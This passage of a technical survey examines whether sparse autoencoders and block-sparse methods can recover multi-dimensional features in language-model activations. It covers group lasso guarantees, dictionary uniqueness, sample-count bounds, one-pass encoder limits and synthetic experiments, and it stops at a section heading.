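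They test this in simulations with 512 coefficients, 64 of them non-zero, and a width of 192. In one example with full groups of four, the relative error was 0.042 for the group lasso and 0.344 for the lasso. They then used groups of 16, with 16 groups active and, on average, only a quarter of the coefficients in each non-zero. The group lasso's error rose to 0.669, while the lasso's was 0.362. The active groups now contained 256 coefficients, more than the 192 measurements, so even a method that knew which groups were active could not have determined all 256.

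The group lasso failed in a different way when group sizes were uneven. Huang and Zhang created 32 large groups and 32 groups of one coefficient, then made four of the 64 groups active. The group lasso did best when all four were large, and its lead over the lasso shrank when two were single coefficients. When all four were single coefficients, it did worse than the lasso. Huang and Zhang also warn that the group lasso performs poorly when groups share atoms, but they do not analyse that case.

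In an autoencoder, a one-dimensional feature in a six-dimensional block is a partly filled group. Suppose 20 such features are active and each lies along one atom. The width formula gives a required width of 142 for separate atoms and still 226 for blocks, so grouping increases the width needed. With these numbers, blocks need less width only when the active features use at least 35 coordinates in total, or about 1.7 per block. Grouping also raises the threshold that a one-dimensional feature must exceed to stand out from noise, from 4.5σ as a single atom to 6.5σ as a block.

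Cai and colleagues study the sparse group lasso, which adds an L1 penalty to the group penalty so that unused coefficients inside an active block can be zero. They prove that it needs less width than either penalty alone when b is much larger than log G and each active block uses several of its coordinates but only a small share of them. In the example, log G is 8.3 and b is 6, so adding the L1 penalty would save little width, and it would bring back the incentive to split features.

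### Randomly chosen active blocks

Bajwa, Duarte and Calderbank (2013), in *Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression*, let the dictionary be fixed and make the code random instead. This suits neural networks better, because training has already fixed the dictionary. They assume that:

- every set of s blocks is equally likely to be active;
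- each non-zero coefficient is equally likely to be positive or negative;
- the directions of the coefficient vectors in different active blocks are independent.

The lengths of the coefficient vectors can have any distribution, and coefficients within a block can depend on each other.

Under these assumptions, the L2/L1 programme recovers the code with high probability if s is below a constant times the smaller of

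1/(μ̄²b log(Gb)) and G/(‖D‖² log(Gb))

μ̄ is the largest root-mean-square overlap between any one block and all the others. ‖D‖ is the dictionary's spectral norm, or largest singular value, which is high when many atoms partly align with the same direction. The largest overlap μ must stay below a limit, but below that limit it does not affect how many blocks can be active. For the best dictionaries with a fixed block size, the permitted s grows as d/log(Gb).

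The constants are again too large for the theorem to apply directly. The proof requires 48μ log(Gb) to be below 1/4, but in the GPT-2 example it is 42 even with the smallest possible μ, 0.087. The theorem is more useful for identifying which properties of a dictionary matter.

Bajwa and colleagues tested this with 500 blocks of ten atoms in 858 dimensions. They compared four dictionaries whose largest cosine between two atoms was about 0.2 but whose spectral norms ranged from 3.4 to 13.2. Recovery was consistently better at lower norms. When they instead kept the norm at about 3.4 and compared largest cosines of 0.12 and 0.20, performance hardly changed, so the cosines between atoms matter little. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the spectral norm from that of subspace overlap, because the largest overlap rose from 0.30 to 0.85 across the first four dictionaries and was nearly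 equal in the other two.

The randomness assumptions are hard to defend for language. A month and a year often appear in the same date, so some sets of blocks are much more likely than others to be active together. A feature such as the weekday cone, whose intensity coordinate is always positive, violates the assumption about signs.

### What reading features out in one pass costs

All these guarantees concern solvers that process each activation in several steps, whereas an amortised encoder applies one linear map and then a threshold. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study how much extra width this restriction requires for one-dimensional features. They call a feature linearly accessible if a fixed probe direction gives its value to within a small error for every code with at most s active features. For m features, a width of order s² log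 m is sufficient, and at least order (s²/log s) log(m/s) is necessary. A nonlinear decoder needs only order s log(m/s). Ignoring constants, the sufficient width for s = 20 and m = 4,096 is about 3,300 for linear readout and 106 for nonlinear decoding.

The lower bound holds even if the probes point in different directions from the features. The responses of every probe to every feature form an m × m matrix with diagonal entries close to 1 and rank at most d. When the rank is this low, the off-diagonal entries cannot all be small. Garg and colleagues apply this to many submatrices and show that, if d is too small, some probe responds noticeably to at least 2s other features. At least s of those responses have the same sign, so the probe gives a false reading when those s features are active together. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as a ReLU does not change the bound's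 growth rate.

Garg and colleagues don't consider blocks, but their lower bound extends to some block encoders. If an encoder could recover all the coordinates of every block linearly, restricting the codes to one fixed atom per block would make it a linear encoder for G one-dimensional features, so the bound applies with m = G. The bound also applies to encoders that activate a block when its code is longer than a fixed threshold, as in the Group Lasso featurizer. A block's code is at least as long as its component in any direction, so interference that pushes a linear probe in that direction over the threshold also pushes the length over it. The argument doesn't cover gates that keep the s longest blocks, because their cut-off changes with each activation. The original proof also needs m to be above roughly 5s³, or 40,000 for s = 20, so with 4,096 blocks the result indicates a trend rather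 than a strict limit.

The quadratic cost comes from requiring success on every possible set of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes one set, draws the dictionary at random and asks only for a high probability of success. Without noise, it is enough that

d ≥ (2s/ε²) log(2m/p)

where ε is the permitted error and p the probability of failure. The width now grows in proportion to s. For 4,096 features, an error of 0.5 (enough to tell a coefficient of 1 from 0) and a 1% chance of failure, 20 active features need a width of about 2,200. At a width of 768, the formula covers seven.

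A similar estimate for blocks suggests that a single pass is close to its limit in the GPT-2 example. If 20 random blocks each contribute a vector of length 1, a typical inactive block scores about 0.4, as noted earlier, but the highest-scoring of the 4,076 inactive blocks would reach about 0.8. Interference also lowers some of the active blocks' scores, and the lowest of the 20 would be about 0.8 too. An encoder that scores blocks by projection would therefore often make at least one mistake, even with the correct dictionary and features of equal strength.

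The network may be subject to the same limit. Each layer begins by applying linear maps to the activation, so the next layer can most easily use features that are linearly accessible. That would favour packing features so that a simple encoder can also recover them. But Vompa points out that transformers can implement iterative decoding over several layers, so they could pack features more densely than a one-pass encoder can handle. How far language models do this is unknown.

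Vompa also compared encoders on real models, using one-dimensional features and 32 active atoms. On activations from the vision model CLIP, a one-pass TopK encoder explained 70.0% of the variance. Sixteen rounds of correction raised this to 75.8%, and matching pursuit reached 76.2%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, replacing the activations with TopK reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. The increase was 0.041 with matching pursuit and 0.132 with sixteen rounds of correction. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large coefficients in the language model's activations, which matching pursuit removes before it selects weaker features. Each encoder trained its own dictionary, so the gains may come partly from better dictionaries.

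## When the data determine the subspaces, and how many activations that takes

The last two sections assumed a known dictionary, but an analyst has only the activations and has to find the dictionary and the codes together. If two different dictionaries reproduce the activations equally well, no algorithm can determine from the activations alone which one the network uses.

### Uniqueness for atoms and for blocks

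Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem compares the true dictionary of single atoms with any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the activations exactly and just as sparsely. The theorem requires the true dictionary to give different activations for different s-sparse codes, but doesn't require this of the other dictionary.

Kong and Lucey (2015), in *On the Uniqueness of Group Sparse Coding*, prove a version for blocks. They require the block restricted isometry constant δ_2s to be below 1, which makes block s-sparse codes unique. If another dictionary can use at most s of its blocks to reproduce any activation that s true blocks can produce, then it has the same subspaces and can differ only in the order of the blocks and the basis inside each.

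The activations that one set of s blocks can produce fill a subspace of sb dimensions. The rival dictionary must cover this subspace with the spans of its own sets of s blocks. There are only finitely many such sets, and finitely many smaller subspaces cannot cover a larger one, just as finitely many lines cannot cover a plane. So one of the rival's sets must span the whole subspace.

The span of blocks 1 and 2 intersects the span of blocks 1 and 3 only in the subspace of block 1. The spans of the matching rival sets must intersect in the same subspace, so one rival block spans it. For larger s, the same reasoning removes one block at a time.

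The theorem of Kong and Lucey rests on several strong assumptions:

- The activations contain no noise, and the rival reproduces them exactly.
- The rival has the same number of blocks G and the same block size b as the true dictionary, and also uses at most s blocks at a time.
- Every set of s blocks occurs, with every possible combination of coordinates.

An analyst of a real network knows neither G nor b. If an alternative decomposition can have larger blocks, uniqueness fails, because merging blocks never increases the number of active blocks.

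The assumption about coordinates is stricter than necessary. If a feature's values fill a circle, they determine its plane, since any line through the origin meets the circle in only two points. Seven fixed points representing the weekdays don't determine the plane, because seven lines cover them. An alternative dictionary with suitable spare capacity could put each day in a different block and use that block's other dimension for something else.

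### Features that the data cannot separate

Suppose two one-dimensional features always fire together but their values vary independently, so their combined contributions fill a plane. Any two directions that span this plane can reproduce those contributions with two active atoms, so counting active atoms cannot identify the true pair. A dictionary with blocks of size two uses one active block whether the plane holds one irreducible feature or two separate ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) excludes this case from its recovery theorem for the same reason.

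The distribution of values can sometimes show whether a plane holds one two-dimensional feature or a pair of one-dimensional features, even when the support can't. Independent component analysis looks for directions along which the values are statistically independent, and it can find the pair if at most one of the two features is Gaussian. The irreducibility test of Engels and colleagues uses similar information. Finding a plane with a block-sparse method therefore doesn't show that the plane holds a multi-dimensional feature.

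A dictionary can also mix the coordinates of features that always occur together. Suppose feature A traces a unit circle in coordinates 1 and 2, feature B traces one in coordinates 3 and 4, and their angles are independent. If A and B always occur together, another dictionary can put coordinates 1 and 3 in one block and coordinates 2 and 4 in another. It reproduces every activation with two active blocks, the same number as the true dictionary, but each block mixes one coordinate of A with one of B.

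The group lasso penalty even favours this rival. The lengths of the true blocks always add up to 1 + 1 = 2. The squares of the rival's two block lengths also add up to 2, so the sum of its lengths is at most 2, and equals 2 only when the two lengths are equal. On average the sum is about 1.92.

Activations that contain only one of the circles favour the true grouping. The true dictionary represents them with one block of length 1, while the rival generally needs two blocks, with an average total length of 1.27. If we count active blocks, any share of such activations makes the true grouping better than this rival. Under the group lasso, the true grouping is better only if they make up at least about 23% of the activations in which either circle appears.

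Another ambiguity arises when one feature fires only in the presence of another. Peng and colleagues find such hierarchies in their autoencoders, for instance a feature for potatoes within a broader feature for food. They show that the direction of the narrower feature is not unique for single atoms. The same algebra works for blocks. If block B is active only when block A is, then for any b × b matrix M

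D_A z_A + D_B z_B = D_A (z_A − M z_B) + (D_B + D_A M) z_B

The right-hand side tilts B's subspace towards A's and adjusts A's coordinates to compensate. The same blocks stay active, except in rare cases where the adjusted coordinates are exactly zero. The support therefore shows which inputs contain B and which subspace A and B span together, but not B's own subspace.

Dorrell derives a related condition for single atoms with non-negative codes under an L1 penalty. At an optimum, the other features must vary over a wide enough range while a given feature is off. Two features that are never off together fail this condition if their directions are closely aligned. In a small experiment with two atoms, training recovered the features only when they met the condition.

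The codes can be undetermined even when the dictionary is known. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) construct a dictionary with two pairs of atoms in the same plane. For example, one pair could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first pair, and also 0.745 times the sum of the second. Two autoencoders with the same atoms and reconstructions can therefore have different active atoms. A single block spanning the plane removes this ambiguity, but two such blocks would bring it back.

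### Why the proved sample counts are so large

Hillar and Sommer count how many activations guarantee uniqueness for single atoms. Their argument needs s linearly independent activations that have the same true support and also the same support in the rival. With G atoms there are C(G, s) possible supports, where C(G, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from G. By the pigeonhole principle, s · C(G, s) activations from one true support are enough to ensure that at least s of them share a rival support. Doing this for every true support takes

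n = s · C(G, s)²

activations. For 20 active atoms out of 4,096, C(G, s) is about 7 × 10⁵³ and n is about 10¹⁰⁹.

Random coefficients considerably reduce the number of activations needed. If each support occurs s + 1 times with random values, the dictionary is unique with probability one. This takes (s + 1) · C(G, s) activations, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁵. If the supports are random too, some will occur less often than others, so Hillar and Sommer divide the count by the permitted probability of failure. Allowing a 1% chance of failure raises the count to about 10⁵⁷.

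Kong and Lucey give no sample count, but the pigeonhole argument also applies to blocks. Each set of s blocks spans sb dimensions instead of s, so the number of activations becomes sb · C(G, s)². For 20 of 4,096 blocks of size six, that is about 6 × 10¹⁰⁹. Engels and colleagues collected activations from a billion (10⁹) tokens.

The counts are large because of superposition, not simply because there are many unknown subspaces. In *Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces*, Silva, Chen and colleagues (2011) study signals with only one active block each. When the signals are fully observed and in general position, b + 1 signals from each block are enough to determine the subspaces. The total is G(b + 1), or 28,672 for 4,096 blocks of six. A set of b + 1 signals with rank b must come from a single block, so rank tests can find the blocks even when their size is unknown.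 Testing every set of b + 1 signals would take far too long, and Silva and colleagues use the procedure only to prove uniqueness.

This method works only if the same subspace occurs repeatedly. When 20 blocks are active, each set of blocks spans its own 120-dimensional subspace. If all sets are equally likely, the chance that at least two of a billion activations have the same set is below 10⁻³⁵. A practical learning method therefore has to combine information from activations that share only some of their blocks, which the counting argument does not do.

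A count of unknowns gives an idea of how few activations might be enough. Each b-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes b(d − b) numbers to specify, and each activation brings sb unknown coordinates but supplies d equations. For the equations to be at least as numerous as the unknowns, we need

n(d − sb) ≥ Gb(d − b)

With d = 768, b = 6, s = 20 and G = 4,096, this gives about 29,000 activations. With fewer, a continuum of dictionaries would generally fit the data. This count is necessary but does not guarantee uniqueness, and the sufficient count is about 105 orders of magnitude larger.

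For dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions, Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, close most of the corresponding gap. They show that a number of activations of order

G³/(G − s)²

is sufficient, provided that the activations are well spread among the subspaces spanned by G − 1 atoms. For G = 768 and s = 20, the expression is about 810 before constants, while the smaller count of Hillar and Sommer would be about 3 × 10⁴⁰. Cohen and Gillis also summarise earlier results for random codes, in which roughly G log G activations suffice when s is at most of order √G. That is about 5,100 in this example, and an efficient algorithm exists. But neither result covers superposition, and neither concerns blocks.

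The arrangement of the activations matters as well as their number. Three atoms in three dimensions, with two active at a time, define three planes. Cohen and Gillis place three activations on each plane so that a second set of three planes also contains all nine, and both dictionaries fit exactly. If the nine activations are instead divided 4, 3 and 2 among the planes, the dictionary can be unique. Any other plane would contain at most one of the four activations that share a plane, so three other planes could not cover all four. When coefficients are drawn randomly, the coincidence in the first arrangement has probability zero, which is why guarantees for random models require much less data than guarantees for every possible data set.

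### Learning the subspace of a single feature

Dalili and Mahdavi avoid the combinatorial problem by considering one noiseless feature alone, with values spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in a b-dimensional subspace. They prove that if the weight λ of the rank penalty is positive and below t²/b, every global minimum of SASA's objective sends almost every value to the same block. That block's reconstruction spans exactly the feature's subspace, even if the block has more atoms than the feature has dimensions.

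Under the rank penalty, dividing a feature's variance between two blocks increases the total loss, because the lowest possible loss along a direction rises more and more slowly as the variance grows. For a direction with variance v, the lowest possible sum of reconstruction error and penalty is λ − λ²/(4v) when v exceeds λ/2, and v otherwise. A block also cannot specialise in just some of the dimensions, because any part of the sphere with positive probability varies in all b of them.

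This result is about the objective averaged over infinitely many activations. Dalili and Mahdavi separately bound the number needed to estimate the subspace from the main directions of variation in a finite sample. With probability at least 1 − p, every value of the feature lies within ε of the estimated subspace if

n ≥ 128 b² log(2d/p) (t/ε)²

The bound is about 5.5 million activations for b = 6, d = 768, an error of 10% of the radius and a 1% chance of failure.

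But six activations are enough. Without noise or other features, every activation lies in the subspace, and six random points on the sphere are linearly independent with probability one, so they span the subspace exactly. The bound is correct but about a million times too high in this example, so it is little help in estimating how many activations are needed in the harder case where several features are present.

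Dalili and Mahdavi compare their bound with the cost of splitting. Suppose that N fixed atoms cover the feature and only one fires at a time. For every atom to fire at least once with probability 1 − p, they show that it takes at least

(N − 1) log(N(1 − p)/p)

activations. Covering a circle to within 1% of its radius takes 158 atoms, so the minimum is about 1,500 for p = 1%. Their sufficient count for learning the plane to the same accuracy is 61 million. In this case the two bounds do not show that learning the plane needs less data, although the exact count of two activations does. For features of higher dimension, N grows so fast as ε shrinks that the splitting bound eventually exceeds the other. Even then, seeing an atom fire once is not enough to learn its direction accurately from noisy data.

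We can roughly estimate how many activations are needed when other features are also present. Suppose we know which activations contain a six-dimensional feature of length t, and each also contains 19 other contributions of length t, spread evenly over 768 dimensions. The other features then act like noise with variance 0.025t² in each direction, compared with 0.167t² for the feature. The standard error formula for principal component analysis gives about 13,000 activations for a 10% error. In practice, we would also have to find the activations that contain the feature, which this estimate leaves out.

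### How rarity multiplies the tokens needed

If a feature appears in a fraction f of tokens, collecting m examples takes about m/f tokens. With 20 of 4,096 blocks active, the average block is active once every 205 tokens, so 13,000 examples take about 2.7 million tokens. A feature that appears once in 100,000 tokens would require 1.3 billion tokens. Dalili and Mahdavi trained their main GPT-2 models on 300 million tokens, so a feature would have to appear at least once every 23,000 tokens to provide 13,000 examples.

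Separating features that usually occur together takes even more data. If one of them appears without the other in only 1% of its occurrences, we need 100 times as many tokens to collect the same number of examples that distinguish them. An analyst could choose text in which the features occur apart, but would first need some idea of which features to separate.

Rarity can also change which dictionary minimizes the objective, and no amount of data corrects this, because more tokens only improve the estimate of the minimum. SASA's objective averages the variance a feature contributes over all activations, including those where the feature is absent, so the variance is f t²/b in each direction. When this variance is below λ/2, the best singular value for a block devoted to the feature is zero. With t = 1 and b = 6, a feature that appears once in 10,000 tokens gets no block of its own unless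 λ is below about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

### When the dictionary has the wrong size

The uniqueness theorems above assume that the analyst knows the size of the true dictionary. Peng and colleagues relax this assumption for single atoms with non-negative coefficients. They show that every exact rival that preserves the lengths of sparse codes reasonably well, whatever its size, must use at least s active atoms on some inputs. If the rival has fewer atoms in total than the true dictionary, it must use at least 2s on some inputs.

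They illustrate the result with vocabulary. A person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk could replace the two words with "sidewalktree". The new word shortens some descriptions, but describing a tree alone now takes "sidewalktree" and another word to cancel the sidewalk. If every combination occurs, compound words save space in the dictionary only by making some descriptions longer.

The theorem does not rule out larger alternative dictionaries that use the same number of active atoms. It also requires every set of s atoms to occur with sufficiently varied coefficients. Two atoms that span the weekday plane violate this requirement, because a weekday normally activates both. The theorem therefore cannot show that single atoms are the right description of a multi-dimensional feature, or that one choice of atoms within its plane is correct.

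A second theorem by Peng and colleagues covers learned dictionaries with fewer atoms than the true one. A learned dictionary with m atoms approximately recovers every true atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of all true atoms ranked below the m-th most common. This holds if the dictionary allows the correct number of active atoms and its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. For any two true atoms, each must also be active without the other in at least a fixed share of the cases where it is active.

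If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows as √m. For m = 24,576, this is only about 157, ignoring constant factors. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction, so they expect the bound can be improved.

The theorem predicts that small and large autoencoders should share their most common features. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two text embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 atoms matched a direction in every larger autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Autoencoders trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

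These results are evidence that sparse autoencoders don't find arbitrary directions, but they don't show that the network uses the directions the autoencoders share. If each weekday behaves like a fixed point, many autoencoders could learn the same seven atoms and still all split the weekday plane. Atoms that match with a cosine of 0.7 can also be about 45 degrees apart.

The number of active atoms affected splitting in these experiments too. As the dictionary grew, the atom for words beginning with "a" matched that category less well, then better again in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller autoencoders as many active atoms as the largest. Dalili and Mahdavi likewise found, in synthetic experiments, that allowing fewer active atoms caused much more fragmentation.

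### Agreement between training runs

Nelson and colleagues drop the assumption of a true dictionary and ask whether two autoencoders trained on the same distribution must agree. They prove that the atoms and codes nearly match, up to order and sign, if both autoencoders meet these conditions:

- The reconstruction error is small on every activation.
- The dictionary nearly preserves lengths on the union of any two supports that occur in the data.
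- Every atom appears in two supports that have no other atom in common, and any two atoms also appear in separate supports with no atoms in common.
- Within each support, the coefficients vary enough to fill some region of positive volume.

The second condition is much easier to check than ordinary restricted isometry, because it covers only combinations that the autoencoder uses. The disagreement between the two autoencoders goes to zero as the reconstruction error goes to zero with everything else fixed.

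However, the theorem allows only a very small error. Nelson and colleagues ran experiments on the language model Pythia-160M with 40 active atoms and activations of length 1. In that setting, their theorem requires an error below 0.7% of the activation's length, even with the most favourable values of the other constants. The trained autoencoders had average errors of about 40%, so the theorem cannot explain the level of agreement between runs. Matched atoms from two runs of a standard TopK autoencoder had an average cosine of 0.81, and the sets of active atoms overlapped by 40% (intersection divided by union). Allowing coefficients of either sign raised these figures to 0.87 and 63%.

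The volume condition is a correction that Nelson and colleagues made after their paper was accepted. When they began checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, they found that their original condition on the variety of codes was too weak. Features on curves easily violate the new condition, although Nelson and colleagues call violations "pathological". Two coordinates that trace a circle cover no area if the radius is fixed, but fill part of the plane if it varies. The surface of the weekday cone has no volume in three dimensions.

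Multi-dimensional features also conflict with the condition on supports. If two atoms span a feature's plane and almost always fire together, they appear in separate supports too rarely to be useful, and perhaps never. Replacing atoms with blocks would remove this conflict, since the theorem would then require only that different blocks appear separately. Nelson and colleagues do not prove a block version of the theorem.

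### What remains unproved for several active blocks

None of these results gives a realistic sample count for blocks in superposition with noise, but part of a more general proof exists. The intersection argument works for blocks, and Nelson and colleagues show how to control the corresponding errors for atoms when the spans of different supports are far enough apart. Each block might then need to appear in only a few well-chosen combinations instead of all of them. The difficulty is estimating the span of a combination that may occur only once. A useful theorem would have to show that a block can be learned from activations in which the other active blocks keep changing, and bound the errors those blocks cause.

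A recovery theorem would also have to handle unknown block sizes. Peng and colleagues' result for dictionaries of different sizes does not carry over directly to counting only active blocks, because a single block with b = d would always minimize the count. Counting the coordinates inside active blocks would rule out that solution, but two separate one-dimensional blocks would then count the same as one two-dimensional block. Any theorem that determines the block sizes therefore needs a rule for weighing blocks against coordinates, and conditions under which the true grouping scores best under that rule.

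## Whether trained encoders find known subspaces in synthetic data

No theorem yet covers learning several superposed blocks from a realistic number of activations, so the best evidence comes from experiments on synthetic data. Researchers choose the subspaces, generate activations from them, train a model and check which subspaces it found. A poor score can result from learning the wrong dictionary or from an encoder that uses a good dictionary badly, and some of the experiments can distinguish the two.

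### What a single pass gives up

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) studies the amortisation gap, the difference between the best sparse code an encoder can produce and the best one an unrestricted solver could find. The paper proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity always has this gap if at least two features can be active at once and there are more features than dimensions. The gap remains even when each activation uniquely determines its code.

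If features i and j can be active together, the encoder's output for i must not change when only j changes, so the encoder weights for i must be perpendicular to j's atom. If this holds for every pair, the linear map separates all the features, but a linear map from d dimensions can separate at most d features.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. A measured gap could therefore come from inadequate training rather than from the architecture.

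Inexact coordinates are a less serious failure than wrong blocks because they can be corrected once the right blocks are selected. Suppose an encoder selects the right blocks and computes their coordinates by projecting onto the true subspaces. If the s active contributions all have length 1 and point in random directions, the other s − 1 contributions add an error of about √((s − 1)b/d) to each block's coordinates. This error is 0.39 in the GPT-2 example, where d = 768, b = 6 and s = 20. Refitting the selected blocks together by least squares would remove it.

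### When projection selects the right blocks

The earlier reasoning about the first step of block pursuit also applies to an encoder that keeps the s longest projections onto orthonormal blocks, as the Grassmannian featurizer does. Let t_max and t_min be the lengths of the strongest and weakest active contributions. Every active block scores at least t_min − (s − 1)μt_max and every inactive block at most sμt_max, so the encoder is certain to keep the right blocks if

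(2s − 1)μ < t_min / t_max

With equal strengths, this is the overlap condition for block pursuit. Uneven strengths make the condition stricter. At the smallest possible overlap in the GPT-2 example, 0.087, the guarantee covers six blocks of equal strength but only three if the weakest is half as strong as the strongest. If the weakest is a quarter as strong, it doesn't cover even two. Noise makes the condition stricter still, adding 2η/t_max to the left side if its projection onto each block has length at most η.

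Any feature whose strength can decrease continuously to zero will sometimes violate the condition, however small the overlap. Block pursuit without noise does not have this problem.

This requirement is stricter for a gate with a fixed threshold. The threshold has to lie above every inactive score and below every active score across the whole data set, so t_min and t_max must be bounds for all activations, while a gate that keeps the s longest blocks compares blocks only within one activation.

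Interference rarely reaches these worst-case bounds. In *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) analysed a one-pass encoder with a known dictionary and independent, non-negative features, each represented by a single atom. Their bound on the chance of failure depends on the sum of an atom's squared overlaps with all the others, so one closely aligned pair has a limited effect. However, the bound is too loose for superposition. For features that are either on or off, it becomes uninformative once the dictionary has about twice as many atoms as dimensions, because each atom's squared overlaps with the others then add up to at least 1 on average.

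### What gradient descent provably reaches

Theodosis and colleagues prove one of the few results about training a block encoder. Their autoencoder projects onto each block, applies the block soft-threshold once and decodes with the same weights. They first show that the encoder finds the right blocks, then that gradient descent moves those blocks towards the true ones. The proof assumes that:

- the activations contain no noise, and every block is equally likely to be active;
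- the length of each active block's coordinates lies between fixed limits B_min and B_max;
- within an active block, the coordinates have equal mean squares and are uncorrelated, and products of coordinates from different blocks average to zero;
- both the true and the learned blocks are orthonormal;
- each learned block starts within a distance δ of the true one, where the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries;
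- training follows the gradient averaged over unlimited data.

A suitable threshold exists if

2s(μ + δ) B_max < (1 − δ) B_min

When δ is zero, this is almost the same as the selection condition above. The new term accounts for errors in the learned dictionary, which must be small for the condition to hold. With the GPT-2 example's overlap of 0.087, five active blocks and equal strengths, δ must be below 0.012. By comparison, two six-atom blocks spanning perpendicular subspaces are about 3.5 apart.

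Each training step then shrinks the squared distance to the true block by a fixed fraction, apart from an error term of order b(log d)²/G². Training therefore ends near the true blocks but not exactly at them. The distance is measured between individual atoms, although any rotation of a block would work equally well. Starting close to the true atoms removes this ambiguity and the risk that two learned blocks fit the same feature.

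This theorem is compatible with the amortisation gap. O'Neill and colleagues require exact codes for every sparse input, whereas Theodosis and colleagues require only the correct blocks for inputs of limited strength, and their encoder still shrinks the coordinates and leaves interference in them.

Another experiment tested the method outside these assumptions. It used 10,000 activations of width 950, each combining points from three of 500 random planes, with coordinate lengths between 4 and 5 and strong noise added at three levels. The learned atoms began with an average correlation of only about 0.15 with the true ones. The block autoencoder moved towards the true dictionary at every noise level. At the highest level, it came closer to the true dictionary than an ordinary sparse autoencoder and identified the active blocks, which the ordinary one did not.

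The selection task was easy, though. With the true dictionary, the highest-scoring inactive block would typically reach only about 1.2 even at the highest noise level, well below the threshold of 2 and the active blocks' scores of 4 to 5. There was also little superposition, because the 1,000 atoms only slightly outnumbered the 950 dimensions. A correlation of 0.15 is low, but random directions in 950 dimensions typically have correlations of about 0.03, so the starting point already favoured the right block for each feature.

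### Circles in 200 dimensions

In a much harder test, Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann (2025), in *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, placed 1,600 nearly circular ellipses in random planes of a 200-dimensional space. Each ellipse was active with probability 1/100, so an activation was the sum of 16 random points on average.

Two ordinary sparse autoencoders were trained first, with 8 and 16 atoms per circle. Both found the planes, in that their atoms lay almost entirely inside them, and both used about the right number of atoms per activation. But they recovered only about half of the variance. The larger autoencoder also learned about twice as many atoms per plane, although four are enough when coefficients cannot be negative.

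A one-pass encoder would pick many wrong planes on these data even if it had the true ones. A rough calculation suggests that if it projected onto all 1,600 planes and kept the 16 longest projections, about six would be wrong. Interference from the 16 active circles makes the projections onto some inactive planes longer than the projection onto a typical active one.

Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann then put the atoms into pairs and used the group lasso penalty. Each pair settled in a single true plane, but its two atoms were copies of each other because duplicates lower the penalty. A single atom needs a coefficient of 1 to produce a contribution of length 1 along one direction. Two identical atoms can produce the same contribution with coefficients of 0.5 each, and the Euclidean length of those coefficients is only 0.71. An extra penalty on positive overlaps within a pair made the atoms perpendicular.

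The other problem, several pairs in the same plane, remained unsolved. Non-negative coefficients probably contributed to it, because they restrict each pair to a quarter of its plane. Two pairs pointing in opposite directions can represent the whole circle, but points in the remaining quarters need both pairs and have a penalty of up to 1.41. With four pairs, one for each quarter, the penalty is 1 everywhere. The training objective therefore favours four pairs per plane, although one pair with signed coefficients would be enough.

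In another test, they shuffled the trained atoms among the pairs and resumed training. Training did not restore the original pairs. The penalty is lower when atoms that fire together share a block, but it provides no gradient that moves an atom from one block to another. The good grouping in the first run therefore depended on both atoms in each pair moving toward the same plane early in training. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann suggested periodically reassigning atoms according to how often they fire together, but did not try it.

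### Mixtures of manifolds

The block designs of Fel and colleagues allow signed coefficients, and they did far better on a smaller problem. The data contained 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices, which span two or three dimensions each. Random orthonormal frames placed the features in the activation space, although their dimensions added up to roughly 240. Each of the 300,000 training activations was the noiseless sum of four features, scaled so that all features had the same average strength.

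Fel and colleagues matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the feature's variance that block alone reconstructed. They allowed the ordinary TopK autoencoder as many atoms as the feature has dimensions. The average R², the share of variance explained, was between 0.93 and 0.97 for the three block designs and about 0.53 for TopK. An oracle that was given the active subspaces and fitted them by least squares reached 0.99.

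The block designs come about as close to the oracle as a simple projection encoder can. Even with the true subspaces and perfect selection, interference from the other three active features would limit such an encoder to an average of about 0.96. Training therefore seems to have found nearly the right subspaces, and most of the remaining gap is expected from a single-pass encoder.

The score gives little weight to weak contributions, so an encoder can score well while missing many of them. The coordinate of a line segment is uniformly distributed between −1.73 and 1.73. An encoder that missed every value between −0.3 and 0.3 would miss 17% of the feature's appearances but only 0.5% of its variance. Merging features into one block also has little effect on the score. If a block held three unrelated line segments, the other two would interfere in only about 5% of the activations that contain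 the first, and R² would fall by about 0.05. Fel and colleagues also report the best configuration from a sweep over block size, number of blocks and number of active blocks. Choosing the best configuration this way requires the true features, which are unknown for real activations.

Fel and colleagues also tested two other methods that use multi-dimensional units. SMixAE, which routes the code through several small bottlenecks, scored 0.71. Allowing signed codes and selecting the longest blocks separately for each activation raised this to 0.85. MFA, a mixture of factor analysers, scored 0.38. It treats each activation as coming from one subspace, and when several fit, it takes a weighted average of them instead of a sum. When they kept the subspaces MFA had learned but selected several per activation and fitted them jointly, in some cases after brief further training, the score rose to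 0.88. MFA had therefore learned useful subspaces that its decoding could not combine.

### Splits that change with the random seed

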